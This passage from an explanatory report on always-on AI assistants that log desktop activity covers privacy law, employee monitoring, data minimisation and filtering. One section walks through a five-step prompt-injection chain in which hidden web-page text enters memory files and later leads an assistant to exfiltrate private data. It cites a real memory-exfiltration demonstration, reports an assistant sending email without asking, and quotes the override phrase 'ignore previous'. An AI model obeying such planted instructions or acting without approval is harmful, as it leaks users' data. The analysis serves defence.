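Chatrie had turned on Google's location history, which was optional. If people can choose to let a company keep such a record and still have a constitutional right to privacy in it, the fact that Google searches are voluntary should matter less than it did in the lead opinion in *Kurtz*. The same argument would apply to an activity log, which is also optional and often reveals more than a few hours of location data. But *Chatrie* was about location, and courts may decline to extend it to searches or logs. The dissenting justices evidently expect the ruling to have a wide effect, since CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers 'major win' for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026) reports that they warned of "seismic" implications.

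The ruling does not stop police from using such warrants. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records* notes that the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was specific enough and had sufficient grounds. A valid warrant would also cover an activity log, so where the log is stored may matter more to a user than the constitutional question. If police asked Microsoft which Recall users had viewed a certain page, Microsoft could not tell them from snapshots that never left users' PCs. OpenAI could not hand over events it had already discarded, but it could hand over any part of a memory file that had been included in a stored conversation. The copies Instinct retains would be easier to obtain than the data from Recall or OpenAI. A court can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete.

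### Instructions in what the assistant reads

A malicious web page could expose the log without any malware on the computer, by using a prompt injection to make the assistant look up private information and send it somewhere. Any assistant that reads web pages faces this risk. The Letter Two's *OpenAI's Chronicle looks a lot like Microsoft's Recall* (2026) explains that continuous recording increases it, because an assistant that runs all day reads even pages the user barely looked at, rather than only what the user gives it on request.

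The accessibility interface may make this worse. Web designers often add text that is invisible on the page but available to screen readers, for example to describe an unlabelled button. An attacker could hide instructions the same way, and Computer History might record them even though the user never saw them.

For such an instruction to turn the log into a leak, several things would have to go wrong in order.

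1. The assistant records the attacker's text as part of an event.
2. The summarising model keeps the instruction when it writes the memory file, instead of leaving it out or merely noting that the page contained one.
3. The assistant reads that file days later while working on something else, and obeys.
4. It collects private text from other memory files.
5. It sends the text out, perhaps in a message or as part of a web address that it opens.

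The delay helps the attacker because, by the third step, the user has closed the page and has no reason to connect it with what the assistant is doing. The assistant may also be able to do more by then. The part that writes summaries only needs to read events and save text, but a later session may be able to use a browser, open files or send messages.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated the whole attack sequence against Computer History. Neither OpenAI's warning about malicious websites nor the blog post *Computer History* reports an attack. Researchers have demonstrated the main parts on related products. In September 2024 Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious page could plant an instruction in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI closed the route the conversations took out of the app. Captain Compliance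 reports that in 2026 Alex Cohen, a start-up founder testing Instinct, deleted his account after seeing how easily the assistant followed instructions in incoming email.

The fifth step is the easiest to block. By default, OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages asks the user to approve each message and its recipients, so an attacker would need the user to carelessly approve a strange request, or would need another way to send the data that requires no approval. In contrast, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, who tested Instinct, reported that it sent an email from her account without asking. The message was harmless and no attacker was involved, but an attacker's instructions could also lead the assistant to send email without approval.

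Blocking the instructions earlier is harder. *Computer History* gives programmers a short script that stops Codex when phrases such as "ignore previous" appear, but describes the script as crude. An attacker can evade it by using other words. OpenAI recommends pausing the recorder before working with untrusted content, but that requires the user to suspect a page before opening it.

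## What does the law require of such a log?

European law requires a company that handles an activity log to have a specific purpose for it, to collect only what it needs for that purpose, and to delete the log afterwards. It also bans the use of data that reveals a person's health, religion or sexuality unless an exception applies. The United States has no general law of this kind, and its regulators mostly act when a company has misled people. No court appears to have ruled on an always-on assistant yet, so lawyers reason from cases about social networks, public registers and office monitoring.

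### Purpose, minimisation and storage

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including an activity log attached to an account. A company needs a legal ground for using the data, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not override. Whatever the ground, the company must also follow the principles in Article 5, even if the user has consented to recording.

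Under purpose limitation, a company must name a specific purpose when it collects data and may not later use the data in a way that conflicts with that purpose. That is difficult for a company that advertises its assistant as helping with almost anything. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. Finding recently used documents would be specific enough, but it would justify much less recording.

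Data minimisation limits collection to what is necessary for the purpose. The makers argue that each extra application makes the assistant more useful, but that does not show that the extra data is necessary. In October 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the principle prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has gathered for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. The ruling does not transfer directly to an assistant, which is not an advertising business and whose users want it to remember things. It does suggest that recording everything and keeping it indefinitely would be hard to defend.

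Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep identifiable data only as long as it needs the data for its purpose, but the regulation sets no number of days. OpenAI's 48-hour limit for raw events is easier to justify than keeping memory files on the Mac until the user deletes them. A company that breaks any of these principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

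The GDPR does not apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household reasons. Someone who logs their own evenings on their own computer is probably exempt, even though the log contains messages from friends. OpenAI is not exempt when its servers summarise that log. Microsoft's responsibility for Recall is less clear. It receives no snapshots, so it can argue that it does not process them. If so, no company owes the duties in Article 5 for a private user's snapshots. Keeping the log on the device reduces the danger from the company, but it may leave the friends with nobody to complain to.

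### Sensitive data and access to the device

Article 9 prohibits the processing of special category data. This covers data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. In the invented log, the pregnancy is therefore health data, but the severance offer is ordinary personal data because the list doesn't include financial information.

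A company needs one of ten exceptions to process special category data. The obvious one for an assistant is explicit consent, which a user can give by turning on a clearly described feature. But the user can consent only for themselves. If the log belongs to the HR officer, it records Khan's pregnancy without Khan's consent.

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, separately requires a company to get the user's consent before it stores any information on a device or reads information already there, whether or not the information is personal. There are two exceptions, one for transmitting a communication and one for access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

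An assistant that reads the screen and sends events to a server probably falls under this rule. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took that view of similar software in guidelines adopted in October 2024. The guidelines cover information that a program produces on the device and then sends to the company. A maker could plausibly argue that recording needs no further consent because anyone who turns on a recorder has explicitly requested it, but that argument would not cover training models on the results. Permission given to macOS is probably not enough either, because Apple's dialog covers what a program can access but not what its maker will do with the data.

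### How the Court of Justice treats inference

Logs seldom record explicitly that their owner is ill or gay, but Article 9 also covers data that reveals such facts indirectly. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that if someone could learn a sensitive fact from data through comparison or deduction, that data gets the same protection as data containing the fact itself. In that case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), the head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania had refused to file a declaration of private interests. The authorities would have published part of the declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner, from which readers can often deduce sexual orientation.

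*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, is much closer to an activity log. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining people's Facebook accounts with records of what they did on other websites and apps, unless they consented. A German court asked whether Article 9 applies when those sites concern, for example, gay dating, a political party or health. The Court of Justice answered that it does if the data allows information in a protected category to be revealed. It added several points that make the protection broad:

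- The information does not have to be true.
- The company does not have to be looking for it.
- It can concern the user or anyone else.
- People do not make such information public merely by visiting a site.
- If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

In October 2024 the Court went a little further in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' orders were health data, even for medicines sold without a prescription. A customer might have been buying for someone else, but it was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer.

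### Applying the judgments to a log of URLs

In the invented log, the user opened a clinic's page with `/prenatal/first-visit` in its URL. The judgments settle some questions about that entry, but others are still open to argument.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A URL can be special category data without stating anything about the user | Settled | The 2022 and 2023 judgments both cover indirect disclosure |
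| The protection applies even if the user is an HR officer who is not pregnant | Settled | The information can be false, or can concern someone else |
| The judgments apply to an assistant that the user chose to turn on | Argument, and probably right | The 2023 case concerned a social network, but the definition of sensitive data does not depend on the type of company |
| One visit to the clinic's page is enough | Argument | The Court left it to the German judges to decide what the visits in that case actually revealed |
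| One such URL brings the whole log under Article 9 | Argument | The rule concerns data collected together without separation, and a maker could say that its filters separate it |

The 2024 pharmacy judgment supports the claim that one visit is enough, because the court accepted a probable inference. But buying a medicine is stronger evidence about someone's health than opening a clinic's web page, which people also do for work, for relatives or by mistake.

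Critics of the broad reading object that it has no natural limit. A shopping list can suggest diabetes and a journey can suggest a visit to a mosque, so if a possible inference is enough, nearly every detailed record becomes special category data. Companies would then need explicit consent for almost everything, and could hardly ever lawfully process data about bystanders like Khan. The UK regulator's guidance avoids some of this by considering whether an organisation intends to draw the inference, but the Court of Justice rejected that test in 2023. Language models also weaken the critics' case, because an inference that once needed an investigator now takes little effort, and an assistant's summarising model may write it down without being prompted.

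A maker that records full URLs would be wise to assume that Article 9 applies to at least some of them. The argument is usually weaker for a log that holds only application names, but the name alone can be enough. In 2021 the regulator in Norway, which also applies the GDPR, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers. It reasoned that simply being a Grindr user strongly suggests that someone belongs to a sexual minority.

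### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to loosen several of these rules. It published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament still has to settle its own, probably in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The existing rules remain in force until the institutions agree on a text (NautaDutilh, *The Digital Omnibus*). As of early December 2026, the proposals have not changed Article 5, Article 9 or the rule on access to devices.

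The Commission's most far-reaching proposal changed the definition of personal data so that the same record could be personal data for one company but not for another, depending on whether each could identify the person. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, gave the example of a supermarket that tracks purchases by customer number. It could claim that it identifies nobody, and then share the purchase history with insurers or advertisers. A company holding activity logs under internal numbers could have tried the same argument. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council decided to keep the existing definition.

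A leaked draft of the Commission's proposal would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, which would have undone the 2022 and 2023 judgments. The Commission dropped that change from the published proposal but kept a narrower one, an exception for special category data that appears incidentally in AI training. The Council's position also allows some use of sensitive data in training, with new safeguards. It is unclear whether a prenatal page in an activity log would count as incidental, because nobody set out to collect it, but a program that records whatever is on the screen will reliably collect such pages.

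The Council also accepted an article that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. Because it includes operation, the article could cover the everyday summarising of logs as well as training. Cornelißen notes that AI companies often rely on this ground already, although its legality is disputed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended both this provision and the exception for incidental data. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, objects in *AI* that the Council's text creates "massive loopholes for AI".

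The Council would let companies access a device without consent when they need to do so to provide a service, measure an audience or keep the device secure. It would also make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). An assistant's maker would probably rely on the exception for providing a service, which resembles the one it can already argue applies.

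### Availability in Europe and the UK enquiry

When OpenAI launched its two recorders, neither was available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. OpenAI released Computer History there, and in the rest of the European Economic Area, a week later. In its note of 20 August, OpenAI mentions only Pro users in those places, although the launch elsewhere had included business accounts.

Chronicle's documentation and OpenAI's release notes give no reason for the exclusions, and the 20 August note does not explain what had changed in a week. OpenAI has held back different kinds of features from the same countries at launch, including the dots agents and public publishing for its website builder. The exclusions are therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI judges the legality of an activity log.

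The UK has its own version of the GDPR with the same basic principles. Its courts may take account of the 2022 and 2023 judgments but are not bound by them, because the UK had already left the EU's legal system. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, looked into Recall as soon as Microsoft announced it, saying it was "making enquiries with Microsoft to understand the safeguards in place" (GZERO Media, 2024). Such an enquiry is a request for information, not a finding that the company broke the law. Microsoft postponed Recall the following month, but security researchers had also publicly criticised it by then, so it is hard to say how much the regulator contributed to the delay.

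### The United States

US federal privacy law protects particular kinds of records held by particular organisations. For example, the medical privacy law HIPAA binds clinics, insurers and their contractors. It protects a patient's file at the clinic, but not an assistant's record, on the patient's laptop, of a visit to the clinic's website. For most other companies, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

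To bring a deception case, the FTC must show a misleading statement or omission. It would struggle to do that over the unencrypted memory files, because OpenAI warns users that they are unencrypted. The FTC can bring an unfairness case without a false promise, but it must show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and they can avoid a feature that is off by default. In Europe, a company must also keep personal data secure and collect no more than it needs, even if it gives users the same warning.

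Regulators in both systems acted against Avast for selling browsing histories. The FTC called the sale unfair and deceptive, while the Czech regulator fined the company 351 million koruna (about $15 million) in April 2024 for passing on the data without a valid legal ground and misinforming users. After the American case, FTC staff wrote in a blog post about enforcement that browsing and location data "are sensitive. Full stop." The post does not bind a court.

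State law fills some of the gap. About twenty states had general consumer privacy statutes in force after new laws took effect in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island on 1 January 2026. The statutes differ considerably, and three are especially relevant to an activity log.

- California counts browsing history, search history and the inferences a company uses to profile someone as personal information. In 2022 its attorney general advised that consumers can ask to see inferences a company has generated about them.
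- Maryland allows companies to collect only the data reasonably necessary for a product the consumer has requested, and requires strict necessity for sensitive data. This is the closest American equivalent to data minimisation.
- Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect it for anything beyond the service the consumer requested, and consumers can sue.

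Washington's law therefore treats a pregnancy inferred from a search much as the Court of Justice does, but it covers only health data. In a state with no such law, the user would depend mainly on the FTC and the promises in the maker's privacy policy.

### Monitoring by employers

Employees may be afraid to refuse a request to record their work, because it could annoy the person who decides their pay. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines, an employee's consent is therefore valid only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. Employers usually have to rely on legitimate interest instead, and show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. In Germany, an employer also needs the agreement of the works council, if there is one, before introducing software that can monitor behaviour or performance.

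France's regulator, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 on 19 December 2024 for excessive monitoring, according to Lewis Silkin's *Real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). The company's software treated staff working from home as inactive if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. It also recorded which websites they visited and which programs they used, and took regular screenshots, according to PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025). The fine also covered cameras that continuously recorded video and sound in the office and break areas.

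The CNIL objected that a period without typing might be a meeting or a phone call, so the software could not measure working time reliably. An assistant would also have to guess what happened during the lunchtime gap in the invented log, but a wrong guess does not normally affect anyone's pay. The CNIL also found that screenshots could capture private messages and passwords. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists breaches of data minimisation and of the duties to have a legal ground, inform staff, keep data secure and assess the risks beforehand.

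The company said in its defence that it had told employees about the software orally and that the measures lasted only 11 weeks, according to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* dates the software's use from September 2021 to October 2022, so the 11 weeks may refer to only part of the monitoring. The fine was low because of the company's small size. Brasseur (2024) reports that a year earlier the CNIL had fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for excessively tracking workers' productivity. Amazon said it strongly disagreed and reserved the right to appeal.

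American employers have much more freedom. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (Reuters, April 2026) reported, based on internal memos, that Meta was installing software on its US-based staff's computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and to take occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta calls it the Model Capability Initiative and uses the data to train agents to operate a computer as people do. In one memo, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth predicted that agents would eventually do most of the work, with staff guiding and checking them.

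Meta replied that it has safeguards for sensitive content and will not use the data in performance reviews. Employees were still deeply concerned, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Reuters reported the programme alongside plans to lay off 10% of the company's staff worldwide, and those plans made it a bad time for employees to refuse. The software collects events similar to those an always-on assistant collects, but it is not such an assistant because it does not use the record to help the person being recorded. It shows that an employer may want an activity log even when the log does not help the employee.

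If Meta extended the programme to Europe, it would probably need a justification other than consent, and would probably have to show that training an agent required keystrokes from so many people. In the US, federal law generally lets employers monitor their own computers if they tell staff. New York requires written notice that employees must acknowledge, but does not give them a right to refuse the monitoring. California's privacy law has covered employees since 2023, but Washington's health-data law excludes people acting as employees.

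Two changes to EU law could weaken employees' position. Under the AI Act, systems that monitor and evaluate workers are high-risk, but lawmakers agreed in June 2026 to delay the obligations for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The Digital Omnibus would also weaken employees' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026). Uber drivers, for instance, have used the GDPR's right of access to see the data the company held on them and defend their rights at work.

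In a company account, the administrator and each employee must both choose to turn on Computer History. That is better than recording everyone automatically, but an employee's choice is weak legal consent if a manager expects the whole team to turn the feature on. A European employer would still need its own legal ground for the recording and would have to tell staff who can read the results.

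## How much can the assistant avoid collecting?

The maker of an always-on assistant controls how much the assistant collects by choosing which signals to capture, in how much detail, how often, and where to process them. A cautious maker might capture application switches but no typing, keep the name of a website but not of the page, check the screen every five minutes instead of continuously, and summarise the data on the laptop instead of a server. Each of these limits makes the log less revealing but usually makes the assistant worse at some task. European law requires companies to collect only what they need, but lets them choose the settings.

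### The severance log at four levels of detail

The table shows what would remain of the six entries in the invented log with the severance offer, using recorders that each keep less than the one before. The hourly totals are based on the assumption that the user stayed on the job site until ten o'clock and was active before and after the lunchtime gap.

| What the recorder keeps | The morning as recorded | What someone can still infer | What the assistant loses |
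|---|---|---|---|
| Full entries | All six entries | R. Khan's name, a severance offer, a pregnancy, a job search | Nothing |
| Domains and file types | Word document 09:02, search engine 09:06, clinic's site 09:07, messaging app 09:15, job site 09:19, gap 12:01–12:48 | A health matter and a possible job search, minutes apart | Finding things by name or subject |
| Application categories with hourly totals | 09:00–10:00: documents 4 minutes, web 50, messaging 4. 12:00–13:00: 13 minutes of activity | Working hours and breaks | Finding any particular item, or picking up an interrupted task |
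| Nothing until the user asks | No entries | Only what the user later shares | Questions about the past, and suggestions based on habits |

Keeping only the domain of each URL and the type of each file removes Khan's name, the word "prenatal" and the whole search query. The recorder has to remove these details everywhere they appear, including window titles, where Word displays the file name, and recorded typing, which includes the query. Even then, a record of a document, a search, a clinic, a conversation and a job site within 17 minutes suggests that something has happened to the user's health or job. The domain alone can also reveal the subject if it belongs to a fertility clinic rather than a general hospital, which uses one domain for every department.

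At this level the assistant can't search for "the severance letter", but it might be able to find the document from before lunch. The log would show that a spreadsheet was at the front of the screen until 12:15. The Mac separately records when the user last opened each file, so the assistant could look for a spreadsheet opened shortly before then. This fails if the user has opened the file again since.

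The ifanr test of Computer History offers some support for this design. To find the forgotten shop in Chrome's history, the assistant needed only a site and a time from its log, and a log of domains would hold both. Chrome already had the full address, so a log of domains would have avoided copying it and sending it to OpenAI before anyone had asked a question. However, the reviewer complained that retrieval often took five or six minutes, long enough for him to forget again what he was looking for, and an assistant that started with less detail would probably take longer.

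Hourly totals hide the order of events and which pages were opened, so nobody could tell that the user visited the clinic's page or sent the messages afterwards. *Beyond Screen Time* found that detailed app logs reveal daily routines, movements between apps and individual patterns that a single daily total hides. Hourly totals fall in between, since they hide the movements but still show over several weeks when someone starts work, takes breaks and stays up late. They would also reveal more if the recorder sorted websites by subject instead of counting them all as "web". The first hour would then contain eight minutes of health and 41 minutes of job search, which restores most of the original inference.

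A log of hourly totals is nearly useless to an assistant. With only that log, the assistant could report how much of the morning the user spent on messages, as a phone's screen-time report does, but it could not open a file or explain what the user had been working on.

An assistant that stores nothing until the user asks leaves no log to steal or search. OpenAI's Appshots, which are one-off captures of the front window, work this way. These captures are rare, but one can contain more than a log does. If the user shares the severance letter to ask about its terms, OpenAI receives the amount of the offer, which was in none of the six log entries. Unlike with continuous recording, though, the user chose to share that document and knows that OpenAI has it.

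An assistant that keeps no log loses every function that depends on past activity, including the one that most interested MacStories, automating a task just after the user finishes it. The user instead has to decide to record the task before starting it.

### How often the recorder looks

A recorder can also collect less by checking the screen at intervals. In the invented log, a check every five minutes would record the Word document at 09:05, the clinic's page at 09:10, the messaging app at 09:15 and the job site at 09:20. It would miss the search about severance pay and pregnancy, which took less than a minute.

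That would leave out the most revealing entry, but only by luck. If the user had looked at the clinic's page for one minute and spent eight minutes on the search results, the recorder would have kept the search instead. Checking less often also misses documents that the user opens briefly, which may be the ones they later struggle to find. Recording less detail in each entry is more predictable because it always leaves out the same kind of information.

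### Events in place of pictures

On a favourable reading, OpenAI stopped collecting a great deal that the assistant did not need when it replaced Chronicle's screenshots with Computer History's events. A screenshot contains everything in view, including the faces on a video call, a family photograph and any notification that happens to appear. According to Kaspersky, events normally record only the photograph's file name and the call's window title. ifanr calls the approach gentler than its predecessors'. macOS can partly enforce the change, because Computer History does not need the Screen Recording permission and a program without it cannot take pictures of other windows. However, ChatGPT's computer-control agent does need the permission, so anyone who uses both features has granted it to the app.

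Recording text as someone types can be worse for privacy because it is more likely to catch a sentence that the person quickly deletes. Chronicle could miss that sentence if it was typed and deleted between two of its pictures.

An event can also record the application, the window title and the text in separate labelled fields, so someone could find every mention of Khan with an ordinary text search. With a picture of a chat, software has to recognise the text before anyone can search it. For a bystander, being named in an event may therefore be worse than appearing in a picture. A face identifies a stranger only to someone who recognises it or has software that does, but a full name, such as the colleague's in the MacStories file, identifies a person immediately.

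Critics can overstate this difference, because OpenAI also extracted text from Chronicle's screenshots, and both recorders produced the same kind of plain-text memory file. The raw material now stays on the Mac for up to 48 hours, compared with about six hours for Chronicle's screenshots.

The change better protects photographs, video and the people who appear in them. It makes little difference for a web page or a finished document, which both recorders could read. It may have made privacy worse for drafts and private messages, although nobody appears to have published a test comparing the two recorders. OpenAI could also have recorded clicks and application switches without recording typed text.

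### What processing on the device protects

With on-device processing, a model on the user's computer reads the raw record, so the assistant's maker doesn't need to receive it. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall works this way, although Windows may still send Microsoft some diagnostic data, depending on the user's privacy settings.

If the company has no copy of the record, nobody can get one from it, including employees, the police and hackers. On-device processing also prevents anyone from intercepting the record on its way to a server, but this benefit is smaller because assistants normally encrypt what they send.

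Processing recordings on the device does not stop malware or a person at the keyboard, since both can reach data stored there. Encrypting the record is a separate choice and protects against only some intruders. Microsoft ties Recall's keys to one user's Windows Hello identity, so another person with an account on the PC cannot decrypt the snapshots. But according to iTnews, Hagenah said he could extract everything from an ordinary user account despite the encryption. If OpenAI moved its summarising model onto the Mac but left the memory files in plain text, an infostealer could still copy them. OpenAI could also encrypt the files while keeping the model on its servers.

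Unlike Recall, Chronicle processed screen images on a server and stored unencrypted summaries, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* noted in April 2026. Computer History replaced the images with events but still used server processing and unencrypted summaries.

Recall's model has to extract text from a picture and turn it into numbers for searching, which a laptop can do quickly. OpenAI's model has to work out from hundreds of small events what someone was trying to do, and then describe it in prose. A laptop may do that more slowly or less well, and the user would notice the load. *FOCAL* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises desktop activity entirely on the device, and points out that every call to a model that reads images competes with the user's own applications for processing power and memory.

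Developers can choose whether to process data on a server. The Next Web describes Screenpipe, an open-source program that continuously records the screen and sound and processes both on the device. OpenAI let some users of its Atlas browser summarise web pages locally on their Macs, according to the browser's privacy guide.

A maker could also split the work between the device and a server. Lee argues that designers should decide separately where each step runs, weighing privacy, speed, energy and the size of the model. For Computer History, the Mac would write the memory files and contact a server only when the user asks a question. OpenAI would then receive a few relevant paragraphs with each question, rather than every event from the applications the user included. In an office, the employer's own server could do the summarising instead, which would keep the log from the assistant's maker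 but give it to the employer.

### Why differential privacy does not fit

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a calculation hardly depends on any one person's data. A method M provides it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]**

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and software usually meets the condition by adding random noise to the result.

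Differential privacy works well for statistics about many people. Suppose a maker wants to know how many of its users opened a job site yesterday, and the true number is 5,000. With ε set to 1, the software can add noise that changes the count by about one on average. The maker might see 4,999 or 5,002, which is accurate enough for business purposes, and nobody could tell from that number whether Khan opened a job site.

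To open the right document for someone, an assistant needs an exact fact about that person, and the guarantee hides such facts. Suppose the user has opened one of 100 files and the guarantee hides which one. With ε still at 1, even the best method would on average name the right file only 2.7% of the time (e ÷ (e + 99)), compared with 1% for a blind guess. Raising ε enough to make the assistant reliable would remove most of the privacy.

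An assistant's maker can use differential privacy to count how often people use a feature, or to train a model on many users' logs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) note in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* that such training makes the model less useful and takes extra computing power. It also doesn't protect the stored data in a breach, or prevent leaks when the model handles a later request.

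### Experiments on sending less

Zhou and colleagues tested how many personal details a person could leave out of a message to a chatbot without getting a worse answer. Their software could keep a detail such as "New York", generalise it to "a city in the U.S.", or replace it with a label. They aimed to find the most private version of the message that still met a fixed standard of usefulness.

A message with ten personal details has 59,049 possible versions (3 to the power of 10). Trying them all would be slow, so the search took two steps.

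1. The software removed or generalised each detail separately and left the others alone. If the answer got worse both ways, it marked that detail as essential.
2. It then made the other details as vague as it could and restored them a little at a time, trying the more private versions first, until the answer was good enough.

The researchers trained a small model to pick the more private of two versions. Its choices matched those of human judges 71% of the time, and 89% of the time when the judges mostly agreed with each other.

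The researchers ran the search with nine models on 315 real messages to chatbots and 218 medical and legal exam questions. The table shows the results on the real messages for the most and least tolerant models.

| Model | Details removed | Details generalised | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

The experiment allowed no measurable loss in quality. For the real messages, the software put the missing details back into the answer before GPT-4o judged whether it was as good as the answer to the full message. For exam questions, the model had to choose the right answer five times in a row. The percentages therefore show how much people can leave out without making the answers worse, as judged by GPT-4o, but not how quickly answers get worse after that point.

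The results also complicate the case for on-device processing. Qwen2.5-0.5B is small enough to run on a phone, but it needed most of the details to give an equally good answer. GPT-5 needed very few, but it runs on OpenAI's servers. Users may have to choose between giving a weaker model on their device most of the details and sending a few of them to a stronger model on a company's servers.

A product cannot use the search as it is, because for ordinary messages the search compares each answer with the answer to the complete message, which the model has therefore already received. A product would have to predict which details matter. When Zhou and colleagues tested the models on this task, the models predicted poorly and tended to generalise details that they could have removed.

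A similar method might help with an activity log when the user asks a question. Software on the Mac could replace the spreadsheet's name with a label and send only "File 3, spreadsheet, 11:40 to 12:15". The model could reply that File 3 is the one from before lunch, and the Mac would open it without OpenAI learning its name. But if the user asked for "the Harlow budget", the model would need the names. A log is also harder to disguise than a single message. In the experiment, two other models tried to recover the missing details from the message alone and had little success, but someone with a log can use the surrounding entries as clues.

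Yin and colleagues tested a system that is closer to an activity log, but they measured a different reduction, in calls to the model that reads screenshots. One model uses application names and window titles to sort the activity into tasks and decide which screenshots are worth reading, and a second model reads only those. The system made 72.3% fewer calls to the image-reading model than a system that read every screenshot. Its summaries were also better, scoring 0.61 for including the important facts, compared with 0.38 for the other system.

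The improvement may not have come from reading less, because the system also kept a separate memory for each task, which the simpler system lacked. That probably explains why it did so much better when a short visit to YouTube interrupted a longer piece of work, scoring 0.81 for assigning activity to the right task while the simpler system scored 0.03. The sessions were assembled from 2,572 screenshots of tasks such as video editing and making slides, so they contained little of the private activity in a real person's day.

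The system takes a screenshot at every step and only then decides whether to read it. This saves computing power, but the system still collects every screenshot. To collect fewer, it would have to decide from the application name and window title before taking each screenshot, without information about what the user would do next.

Neither experiment measures how much a maker can remove from an activity log before the assistant stops being useful. A direct test would ask one assistant the same questions with each of the four versions of a real log and count its correct answers. A second model would try to guess details of the user's health, money and relationships from each version.

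## Can software filter out the sensitive entries?

Software can keep many, but not all, card numbers, passwords and identity numbers out of an activity log. It lets through most entries that point to a pregnancy or a lost job. This software, called a sensitive-entity filter, looks for particular kinds of item and blocks or masks them before the assistant stores or sends the text. Makers like it because the recorder can still capture full detail.

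### How a filter works

The simplest filters look for fixed patterns. Most payment cards have a 16-digit number whose last digit depends on the others, so software can check whether a number is plausible. It doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. For a valid number, the total is a multiple of ten. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which programmers use for testing, gives 30 and passes, but changing any one digit makes it fail.

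About one in ten random numbers passes the check-digit test for credit card numbers, so a filter needs other evidence. Microsoft's *Credit card number* rates a match as high confidence if a card-related keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters of the number, and as low confidence if the number passes the test but has neither nearby. Argentina's identity numbers have no check digit, so the rule for them in Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* requires a keyword within 250 characters.

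Names and addresses have no fixed format. "Jordan" can be a person or a country, and only the surrounding words show which. A recogniser learns the difference from labelled examples. Privacy Filter, a free model that OpenAI released in 2026, estimates how likely each word or part of a word is to belong to each of eight categories, such as names, addresses, account numbers and secrets (passwords and other credentials). *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes it less likely to hide only half a name.

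A classifier can also assess a whole page or application. If it recognises a shop's payment page or an adult website, the recorder can skip the page without finding each sensitive item on it.

A filter can block, mask or replace the sensitive items it finds. Recall blocks the whole snapshot. Privacy Filter usually masks the item with a label such as PRIVATE_PERSON. Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft, also masks by default, but *SurrogateShield* (2026) notes that the tool can insert generated values instead. An invented name keeps a sentence readable, but an assistant reading it weeks later may mistake the name for a real one.

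### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the filter finds (the term is unrelated to Microsoft's Recall product). Precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive.

**recall = sensitive items found ÷ all sensitive items**

**precision = sensitive items found ÷ all items flagged**

Suppose 200 sensitive items appear on someone's screen each day and a filter catches 98% of them (its recall). It misses four a day on average, or about 1,000 over 250 working days. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of a day with none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If 94% of the items the filter hides are sensitive (its precision), it also hides about a dozen harmless items a day.

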